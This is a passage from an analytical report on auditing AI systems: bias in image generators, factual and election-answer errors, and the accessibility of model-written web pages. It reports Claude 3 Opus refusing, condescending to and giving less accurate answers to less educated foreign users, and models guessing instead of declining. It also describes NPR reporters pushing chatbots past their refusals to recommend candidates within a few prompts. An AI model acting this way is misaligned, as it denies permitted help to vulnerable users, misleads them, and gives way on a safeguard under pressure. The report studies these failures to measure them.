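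The effect of prompt rewriting, usually done by a language model, is easier to isolate. Users of the chat interface normally can't turn off rewriting or see the rewritten prompt, but some developer interfaces return it. An auditor can then compare images made with and without rewriting.

### Cows on pasture

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (November 2026) reported on a study in which DALL-E 3, formerly ChatGPT's default image generator, showed dairy farms as green pasture in 94% of pictures, even when the prompt asked for the reality of most farms. It showed pig farms outdoors in 91%. In rich countries, most farm animals live indoors.

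For *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) made 100 pictures for each of 48 prompts. In a talk described in *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, Sheng gave an example of how a request changed before the picture was made. A request for the reality of most dairy farms became a description of cows "grazing on lush green grass" near a traditional red barn.

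To find the cause, the researchers told the system to use the prompt exactly as written, and checked the returned text to see whether it had obeyed. It always did for the simple prompt "A dairy farm." The image model could draw modern farms, but the rewriting was replacing them. Every picture showed cows on pasture when the system rewrote the dairy prompt, while 60% showed cows indoors, feeding through metal barriers, when it didn't. For "A typical pig farm", the instruction changed the results from 99% outdoors to 82% indoors.

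The evidence that rewriting is the cause comes from the shorter prompts. The 94% figure is not itself evidence of this, because the instruction made the rewrites of that prompt simpler but did not stop them, and 77% of the dairy pictures still showed pasture.

Asking for particular countries complicated the result:

| "A typical dairy farm in ..." | Pictures with pasture, no rewriting | Cows with pasture access in reality |
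|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | Under 3% |
| Germany | 15% | 50% in 2012, with a projected fall to 5% by 2025 |
| New Zealand | 57% | 99% |

With rewriting, at least 90% of the pictures for each of the three countries showed pasture. This was badly wrong for the United States, but for New Zealand it was closer to the truth than the pictures made without rewriting. Without rewriting, the image model put the countries in the right order but showed too many indoor scenes for New Zealand, an error that rewriting had hidden.

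### Rewriting countries into postcards

Urman and colleagues applied the same idea to newer products. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and sent each one in English with no place named and also in versions for 31 combinations of place and language. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

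One measure takes the ten most distinctive words that the rewriting added for a place and calculates the share of prompts that contain at least one of them. That share was 77–96% for Swiss and Nordic settings, where snow and chalets appeared whatever the topic, including politics and advertising. The rewriting also added pyramids to prompts set in Egypt and sombreros to prompts set in Mexico. Rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to those that named no country, which suggests that the systems treat the United States as the default.

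An image model might draw a stereotype even without a rewritten prompt, so a distinctive word in the rewritten prompt doesn't prove that rewriting caused the stereotype in the picture. The researchers therefore gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 to two downloadable image models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for Britain became distinctive only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew some clichés even from the original prompts and rewriting added different ones.

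This design works even when no one can turn off a product's rewriting. But the pictures come from substitute models, so it shows what the rewritten text does in general rather than its exact effect inside ChatGPT. The main test also covered only four English-speaking settings, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results. Auditors still need access to the rewritten text, and Urman and colleagues had to leave out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it had stopped providing that text.

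### How far the older findings hold

Gupta and Brown's count gives the clearest comparison over time, at least for Stable Diffusion. On average, women make up about half of the US workforce in their 20 occupations.

| Version | Pictures showing men | Average distance from 50% | Shortfall of women against US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
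| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

The paper's title says that newer is not fairer, which is true if fairness means equal numbers of women and men. Measured against the actual workforce, the newest of the four versions did best. It drew more women in jobs that women mostly do, which brought those pictures closer to the workforce figures but not always closer to 50%. Women were still badly underrepresented among scientists, at 1–18% of the pictures, depending on the version, compared with 48% of the US workforce.

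SDXL's last place may not reflect its performance in normal use, because the researchers made every image at 512 × 512 pixels to fit a home graphics card, whereas SDXL's developers designed it for 1,024 × 1,024. The paper also contains statistical errors. It puts the overall share of men at 76.4%, with a 95% interval of 75.1% to 78.7%, which isn't centered on the estimate. Treating the images as independent would give an interval of about 75.5% to 77.3%, and allowing for repeated prompts would widen it.

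There is less evidence on gender for commercial products. Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for the five occupations in which the Stable Diffusion versions were most skewed. They report that 68.5% showed men, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion, although 68.5% can't be a share of exactly 100 pictures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 images for each of 30 professions and found that none of its four models was clearly better at matching a one-to-one gender ratio. With 50 images, the usual significance test doesn't distinguish a 32-to-18 split from an even one, so passing such an audit is weak evidence of balance.

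Products also change faster than audits appear. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) had compared models newer than any included in those gender counts.

Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators, including recent products such as GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The study measures how attractive a generator makes each group. It can't show whom a generator draws by default, because the researchers specified each person's race and sex. An audit that relied on scoring software would have reported that newer releases were reducing the problem of unrealistically attractive faces, but people didn't see that improvement in Midjourney's images. By the software's scores, Midjourney's lead over photographs of real people fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. When 550 Americans rated a sample of the faces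 on a seven-point scale, the lead rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

The study's racial results do depend on that software. In every generator, the two main scoring models rated faces from "White" prompts above those from "Black" and "Nigerian" prompts. The scoring models themselves might be biased toward White faces, so the researchers also scored photographs of real people. One model rated White faces 0.23 points higher than Black faces on its standardized scale in photographs and 0.61 points higher in generated pictures. A constant bias in the model would have produced the same gap in both. This is a good control, but human ratings by race would be more convincing, since the scoring models' ratings agreed least for Black faces.

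Downloadable models still overrepresented men as of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the latest products still portray people of different races differently. It is much less certain how often those products show a woman when someone asks for an engineer.

Asking image generators for diversity gives uneven results. In a pilot on five occupations, *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) found that such requests changed Imagen 4's images a lot and DALL-E 3's very little, while Grok-2 often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another. For example, a generator might draw only women when asked for a diverse group of engineers.

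### Disabled people in generated pictures

Disability was largely missing from the early audits. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reported on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people examined generated pictures. Participants repeatedly saw reductive stereotypes. The study identified 17, including unhappy people in wheelchairs and subjects drawn in the style of superhero or horror films. Some pictures also showed assistive equipment incorrectly, or showed the equipment instead of the person. *Disability Representations* (Tevissen, 2024) found that popular generators mostly showed disabled people as old, sad and in manual wheelchairs.

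Later studies measured image generators' tendency to depict disabled people in wheelchairs. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures made with SDXL and DALL-E 3 in July 2025, using 100 pictures per prompt. The pictures for "a person with a disability" resembled those for a person with a mobility impairment more than those for a blind person or a deaf person, especially in SDXL.

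Lichtenberg and colleagues extended this to 17 models and 119,680 images, and wheelchairs dominated the pictures of "disabled" people from every model. About 28.7% of US adults have a disability, but only 12.2% have a mobility impairment, and many of those don't use a wheelchair. Cognitive disabilities are slightly more common, at 13.8%, but the researchers left these out because they are harder to see in a picture.

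Older White women were also 11.4 times as common in images generated with the prompt "disabled" as in images of people with no stated disability. Such a ratio can look dramatic when the group is rare in the comparison images, so an audit should report both shares as well.

The study also casts doubt on a common automatic test of image quality, which scores how well a picture matches its prompt. Pictures with wheelchairs and blindfolds got the highest scores for matching a disability prompt, and the groups of pictures with the most wheelchairs were among the least varied. A developer who used such scores to choose between models could favor the ones that produce stereotypes.

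Automatic scoring is also unreliable for judging tone. When Tian and colleagues compared pictures of people with mental disorders, automatic scoring rated SDXL's as more negative, while human raters found DALL-E 3's more negative. DALL-E 3 produced richer scenes, which can make a picture both more moving and more stereotyped. Lichtenberg and colleagues collected no ratings from disabled people, so their method can measure how often wheelchairs appear but not which portrayals disabled people find demeaning.

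Some of the demand for stereotypes comes from users. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, asked 103 people to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about disability. A one-page lesson on stereotypes made them less likely to use stereotyped pictures. But many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype for that reason. Most disabilities have no visible sign, so a generator that has to make disability recognizable will keep showing wheelchairs. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) examines how disabled communities can set the standard for how they are represented.

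### Mirror, parity or the literal request

People who want generated pictures to match reality can cite the farm images, because inaccurate ones mislead the public about how its food is produced. Sheng and colleagues recommend more representative pictures, particularly when the user asks for images that reflect reality. But what counts as representative depends on the place and date, as New Zealand's cows show, and a child who asked for pictures of pilots would see almost no women if the pictures matched reality.

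Parity, or showing groups in equal shares, avoids presenting the makeup of today's workforce as natural. It is easy to define for men and women but much harder for ancestry, because the size of each share depends on which categories someone lists. It can also produce images that make no sense when the setting rules out equal shares. Popular AI describes OpenAI documentation from March 2025 in which the company aims to show a broader range of people than the most common demographics alone would give, but admits that the result may not fit a particular culture or region.

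Supporters of literalism want the system to draw only what they asked for. Popular AI collects their complaints, including one from a developer who asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends and found that DALL-E 3's rewriting had assigned each child an ethnicity. Rewriting can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment with 1,891 people, rewriting cut by nearly 58% DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 in helping participants reproduce a target image, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*. But literalism doesn't determine which gender to show for "a photo of a nurse". If nothing adds a gender to the prompt, the gender depends on the training data, and the 2023 audits measured the result.

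These positions conflict less if each applies to a different part of the request. A picture should show whatever the user states and whatever the setting implies, such as the people who actually served in the German army in 1943. Auditors can test both without a population figure by counting the pictures that get a stated or implied detail wrong. The choice between mirror and parity then matters only for details that are neither stated nor implied, and the right standard for those depends on the picture's purpose, as with the engineers in the job-fair leaflet.

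A single picture of a nurse can't meet either standard, because both the 87% female share of US nurses and an even split describe groups. Participants in Mack's focus groups suggested showing several different pictures for each request, along with the prompt that produced them. Users could then choose from a range and, if the prompt shown is the final version, see what the system had added.

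## Measuring factual errors and who receives them

Factual audits avoid most of the arguments about what to compare outputs against that complicate audits of images and political essays, because a factual question, such as the date of a job fair, has one correct answer. They are still harder than they look, because an answer can be true but too incomplete to act on, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

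### Questions, reference answers and grades

The auditor first collects questions that people really ask and that have one correct answer on a given day, such as "When does registration close?" rather than "Is the fair worth attending?" Before seeing any output, the auditor writes down each correct answer with its source and date.

A good example is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group, tested AI models' answers to questions about US elections. The researchers asked current and former election officials what voters want to know, and wrote 15 factual questions for each of ten states. For each question, they used official sources to compile everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions. In June 2026 they put the questions to six models in English and Spanish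 and graded every answer as complete and accurate, incomplete, outdated, inaccurate or declined.

These grades need to stay separate because the failures have different causes and consequences. An outdated answer often comes from an old web page, which its owner can take down. A refusal sends the user elsewhere, while a wrong deadline may keep someone from voting. "Incomplete" is the hardest grade to apply. The researchers used it when the core of an answer was right but a voter who followed it could still fail, for example by missing a required step. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. Counting incomplete answers raises the figure to 29%, so a single "error rate" depends heavily on whether the audit includes them.

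### Counting guesses

A language model can produce fluent text whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, and many tests give developers little reason to make it decline to answer instead of guessing. If a test gives zero points for both a wrong answer and no answer, guessing can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics. Models answer without web search and with an instruction to answer only if confident. An AI grader sorts the results into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). With n questions in total:

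accuracy = c / n

guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The firm calls the second measure the "hallucination rate". In autumn 2026 it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It is easy to read the first figure as "59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false", but the rate leaves out every question the model got right. Two invented models show the difference:

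| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong guesses | 6 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 4 | 40 |
| Guessing rate | 6/10 = 60% | 10/50 = 20% |
| False share of the answers given | 6/96 ≈ 6% | 10/60 ≈ 17% |
| Omniscience Index | 84 | 40 |

Model A has three times the guessing rate of Model B but gives fewer false answers, because it can answer more questions correctly. That advantage disappears on questions neither model can answer. If the guessing rates stayed the same, Model A would give 60 false answers to 100 such questions, and Model B would give 20. The guessing rate therefore matters for an employment office whose chatbot gets obscure local questions, and for anyone serving people who can't easily check an answer, such as blind users who ask what a picture shows.

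A model that knows more can still give more false answers if it guesses more often. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a guessing rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a guessing rate of 26%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 false answers and Haiku about 22. GPT-6.2 Astra would give fewer false answers than Gemini 4 Carbon only if it failed to answer correctly less than about a fifth as often. Such a large lead would be surprising, so Astra probably does give more false answers. None of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in daily use, since Artificial Analysis selected questions that current models found difficult and gave the models no web search.

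The index's scoring also determines when a model should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t points and a refusal scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t/(1 + t). The index sets t at 1, so the threshold is 50%. For a question about a registration deadline, an auditor might decide that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, which raises the threshold to 80%. A model that refused every question would score 0 on the index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the 2025 results, so reports should give accuracy alongside the index.

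### Other wordings, and the sources cited

A model can state a fact correctly when asked about it directly but omit it when answering a broader question. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 it accepts a matching signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. In answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the alternative. A test made up of direct questions would have overstated how reliably the models tell voters about the signature option.

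Average accuracy hides this kind of inconsistency. Suppose an auditor asks about 100 facts in five wordings each and 450 of the 500 answers are right. The model might have failed on the same 10 facts in every wording, or on 50 facts in one wording each. An audit should therefore also report the share of facts the model gets right in every wording, which here could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

Auditors need to check both whether a cited page supports the chatbot's claim and whether the page itself is correct. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from cited websites that also seemed to be partly AI-written, so an auditor who only compared claims with citations would have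 missed them.

Citing respectable sources doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the most complete answers, although government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. A lack of citations was a much better warning sign. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

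Auditors can also count how often a chatbot refers people to official sources. States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit that works with state officials, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

The most widely reported audit of this kind came out days before the US elections of November 3, 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a good source of the wording people really use. They had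 collected 151,872 answers by late October, but the error rates come from a smaller October sample.

In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

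The US broadcaster NPR reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through a developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

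Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a model and the product around it can behave differently. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's results also put Claude well behind ChatGPT, with 64% of Sonnet 4.6's English answers complete and accurate compared with 89% of GPT-5.5's, but they don't settle the matter because de la Fuente and colleagues used the API for both. On general benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found API answers slightly more accurate than chat product answers, which gives no reason to expect the API to make Claude look worse. But election safeguards are a special case, and an outside test on Claude's own website would be better evidence than the nonprofit's internal comparison.

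Comparing errors across models can also help identify their cause. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature problem, but five of the six models in the Institute's test gave an older deadline of five business days. When nearly every model makes the same mistake, the likely cause is the available information. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% across models, which suggests the models differed in how well they handled complicated rules.

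In a smaller test of refusals, NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent. An auditor who sent only one message per chat would have recorded a 100% refusal rate.

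OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a September sample. Like OpenAI's estimate of political bias, that figure is calculated over all conversations, so it doesn't measure what happens when a voter does ask.

### News answers

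News is harder to grade than voting rules, because an assistant can report an event correctly and still credit the wrong outlet or present satire as fact. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which professional journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

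EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, while 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Gemini ranked last, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, but EBU and BBC put its rate of sourcing issues at 72% and every other assistant's below 25%. The ranking is therefore mainly evidence about attribution and doesn't show that Gemini got the news wrong more often than the others.

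The graders' employers also have a stake in the result because AI assistants compete with them for readers. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but attribution may matter more to a broadcaster than to someone who only wants to know what happened.

This study was the second round. In the first, which the BBC published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS, an association of security professionals, gives 37% for the second round. That figure presumably refers to the BBC's share of the answers, because the overall rate for all 22 broadcasters was 45%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Further rounds would be needed to cover current assistants, because their makers have replaced the versions tested for the 2025 figures.

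### When accuracy depends on the user

An average error rate can hide that some users get many more errors than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) made this problem well known. Earlier research had found that models endorse more misconceptions when the user seems uneducated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also examined English proficiency and country of origin. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short user biography.

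In one experiment, the biographies differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 school science questions.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| US, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iran, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

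Compared with its accuracy for highly educated users from the US, Claude's accuracy barely changed for highly educated users from Iran, fell by 2.4 percentage points for less educated users from the US, and fell by nearly 25 points for less educated users from Iran. An auditor who varied one trait at a time would have missed almost all of this last drop, so tests should include combinations of traits.

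Llama's column shows why accuracy should be compared between biographies rather than with no biography. Any biography lowered Llama's accuracy by at least 11 points, and accuracy was almost as low for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. A comparison with no biography would therefore make Llama seem to discriminate against everyone. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with any of the biographies.

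Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the experiments, it refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told a less educated Russian that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with the interests he had mentioned, such as fishing, although it answered the same question for others. The researchers read the refusals by hand and judged 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some of its replies imitated broken English.

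Few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their village and schooling, and the researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures. The setup is less artificial now that some chat products remember earlier conversations. However, the results are old, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier. *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (MIT News, 2026) drew new attention to the results as findings about "leading AI models".

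Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may contain prejudices against non-native speakers. Developers also tune models on human ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that match what they already believe. That would teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem uninformed. The study didn't test either explanation.

Later research has varied how people write as well as what they say about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, at different levels of English fluency, and collected answers from 34 downloadable models. The answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their misspellings, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers. These results concern the quality of writing help and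 may not extend to factual accuracy.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tests factual accuracy by rewriting test questions in several varieties of English. One comparison uses only the questions that a model answered correctly in Standard American English. When these questions, taken from a general knowledge test, were rewritten in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, Gemma 2B answered 94.0% correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 97.4% correctly. Because the standard version scores 100% by design, any change, including random variation between runs, can only lower the dialect's score. The true losses are therefore probably smaller than these scores suggest. A fair comparison would also include the questions that the model first got wrong and count changes in both directions, as in a paired prompt test.

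Studies seem to disagree about whether models perform worse in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025), five models averaged 70.9% on teaching tasks in English, 67.4% in Arabic and 49.7% in Telugu, a major language of southern India. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) also reports that Llama 3.1 gave worse answers outside English, though it used only 54 questions. But *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about notable events, found that for 10 of 16 countries, asking in the local language changed accuracy by less than 3% on average.

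De la Fuente and colleagues' results suggest why. The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. About two-thirds of that decline came from incomplete answers, which got the main point right but left out a deadline or an exception. On whether someone can vote by mail in their state, 77% of English answers were complete but only 42% of Spanish ones. A quiz that asks for one fact at a time, as *TiEBe* largely does, can't detect such omissions. The overall gap is also too large to be noise, since it would be nearly three standard errors even if the six models' answers to a question carried no more information than a single answer.

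However, when the researchers gave the models false or misleading claims about elections, the models refuted them almost as often in Spanish (89% of the time) as in English (91%). News organizations have already debunked many such claims, so the models had plenty of material to draw on. But one in six of those Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of the English ones, so Spanish speakers had fewer ways to check them.

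Refusals should also be compared by group. In the seven-product test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

All of these tests use invented users or translated questions. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III at MIT on how chatbots' election answers differ between users. The researchers told Hsu it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyze the data with statistical rigor.

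## Checking the web pages that models write

Suppose an employment office asks a coding model for a web page about a job fair, with a map and a registration form. The page can give the right date and still be unusable for some jobseekers. Software can check much of it against WCAG in seconds, so an auditor can test thousands of generated pages for little money. But the software can't check rules that require human judgment.

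### What an automated checker does

The auditor first opens the page in a real browser, usually one that a script controls. The browser runs the page's code, applies its style rules and builds a tree of its elements. A checker such as axe-core, a free tool from the accessibility company Deque, then goes through the tree. Each of the checker's rules tests every element of one kind, such as form fields. Reading the source file isn't enough, because the color of a line of text may depend on several style rules that the browser combines.

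This fragment of the job-fair page looks fine on screen but contains three faults:

```html
<style>
  .deadline { color: #999999; background: #ffffff; }
</style>

<p class="deadline">Registration closes on May 4.</p>

<a href="/map"><img src="map.png" alt=""></a>

Email <input type="email" name="email">
```

The deadline is in pale gray on white. WCAG defines contrast as (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colors, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. This gray has a luminance of about 0.32, so its contrast with white is 1.05/0.37, or about 2.8. Level AA requires at least 4.5. Darkening the gray to #767676 would raise the ratio just enough to pass.

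The link contains only a picture with empty alt text, so a screen reader has no name to announce. Writing "Map of the venue" as the alt text would fix this. In the last line, the word "Email" sits next to the field, but nothing in the code connects them, so a blind user may hear only that there is a text box. Putting the word in a label element tied to the field would fix this.

Axe-core also rates the likely impact of each fault. In the rule list of Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report*, a 2026 test of coding models, low contrast and unnamed links are "serious" and an unlabeled field is "critical".

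A checker tests a page only in its current state. If an error message appears after a form is submitted, a script must submit the form before the checker can test the message. When text lies over a photograph, axe-core flags it for human review instead of reporting a fault. HTTP Archive (2025), a project that scans millions of websites, cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool detected less than half of the accessibility errors. A clean result therefore means only that the tool found none of the faults it checks for.

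### AIMAC

AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker, applies this procedure to many models. The GAAD Foundation, the nonprofit behind Global Accessibility Awareness Day, launched it in 2025 with the software company ServiceNow, according to the foundation's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation Launches AI Accessibility Checker with ServiceNow* (2025). For the January 2026 edition, 37 models each wrote 28 kinds of page, such as a sports site and a government site. The prompts didn't mention accessibility. Axe-core checked every page against WCAG 2.2 AA, and each model's result is its median score over the 28 pages. Lower scores are better, and 0 means axe-core found no serious or critical faults.

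Each type of fault on a page adds to the page's score:

score = weight × (1 + k × log₂N)

Here N is the number of times the fault occurs. The weight is 5 for critical faults and 2 for serious ones. The factor k is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.33 for contrast and 0.5 for other serious faults.

Suppose the job-fair page has one unlabeled field and fifty pieces of pale gray text. The field scores 5, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The contrast faults score 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 5.64) ≈ 5.7, so the page's total is 10.7.

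The score uses a logarithm because one careless style rule can cause all fifty contrast faults, and one edit can fix them. Doubling the contrast faults therefore adds only 0.66 points, and a page with a hundred of them scores 6.4, less than the 8.75 for a page with two unlabeled fields. The foundation scores missing labels higher because they block screen reader users completely. Someone with low vision who can't read most of the text might weigh the faults differently, so an audit that uses such a score should also publish the number of faults of each type.

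| Model | Median score | Cost of 28 pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 2.77 | $95.45 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 3.05 | $1.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.47 | $2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5.42 | $0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.06 | $19.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.65 | $3.35 |

GPT 5.2 Pro came first. Its median falls between the scores for a page with two contrast faults and a page with three. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last, with a score close to that of the job-fair example. Its 28 pages had 47 links without names and 29 form controls without labels. Low contrast made up 82.8% of all violations in the benchmark.

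The ranking is based on one page per model for each kind of site, so the noise could be large. On the government site, GPT 5.2 Codex scored 7.66, more than twice its median, while o4-mini, which ranked 15th overall, scored 0. The foundation reports that the top two and bottom four places stayed the same under different scoring settings, but ranks 6 to 16 changed. These tests rescored the same pages. Measuring how much the ranking would change if the models wrote new ones would require generating pages repeatedly.

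A newer edition of AIMAC covers 42 models. In its *Automotive* results, GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4 scored 0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.49, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.63. The formula gives exactly the Opus score for a page with eight critical faults of one type and 30 contrast faults (16.25 + 5.24 = 21.49). Each score again comes from a single page, so the results are poor evidence for ranking the models, though a page with eight critical faults is bad regardless of rank. The companies have since released newer models.

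### Models compared with people

Whether these scores are good or bad depends on what people produce. AIMAC's *Government* page reports that the models' pages averaged 9.4 detected issues, 74.6% fewer than the average of 37.2 for real government sites. But axe-core counted the models' issues, while WAVE, a checker from the accessibility organization WebAIM, counted the real sites'. The two tools have different rules and count differently, so the percentage is nearly meaningless, though AIMAC discloses the difference. Real home pages also contain cookie notices, embedded maps and years of edits by different people, unlike test pages written in one go.

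Davies (2026), in *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, ran axe-core on 59,400 product pages from online shops, and about 96% failed at least one WCAG A or AA check. AIMAC also used axe-core, and 75 of its 79 government and automotive pages (95%) scored above zero. The models' pages were therefore about as likely as the shops' pages to have a detectable fault.

AIMAC's pages were much less likely to have a critical fault. Davies found critical faults on 64% of the product pages, while AIMAC's counts show them on 4 of the 37 government pages and 13 of the 42 automotive ones. Some of that difference may arise because product pages have more buttons and menus to get wrong, and because Davies tested the mobile layout.

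*Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison. The researchers had a model summarize the code of ten real web projects, block by block. A separate copy of the model then rewrote each block from its summary, without seeing the original code or any mention of accessibility. The researchers checked that the rebuilt pages looked like the originals, then ran two accessibility checkers on both versions. They measured the share of elements that had a fault, out of those that could have one.

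With IBM's checker, the average was 42.5% for the human code, 34.7% for GPT-4o and 34.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. With a second checker, QualWeb, the averages were 12.5%, 10.5% and 11.3%. The models made fewer mistakes than the human coders with contrast and alt text but more with ARIA, a set of code attributes that tell assistive software what a custom button or menu is and does.

The models' lead on IBM's checker comes mostly from two projects, the Flutter and Foundation websites. Without them, the averages would be 38.0% for people and 36.3% for GPT-4o. The human code did better in four of the ten projects. The models were also filling in pages that people had designed, and they may have seen these popular public projects in training. The study gives no sign that models write much worse code than people, but it is weak evidence that they write better code.

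### Did AI make the web less accessible?

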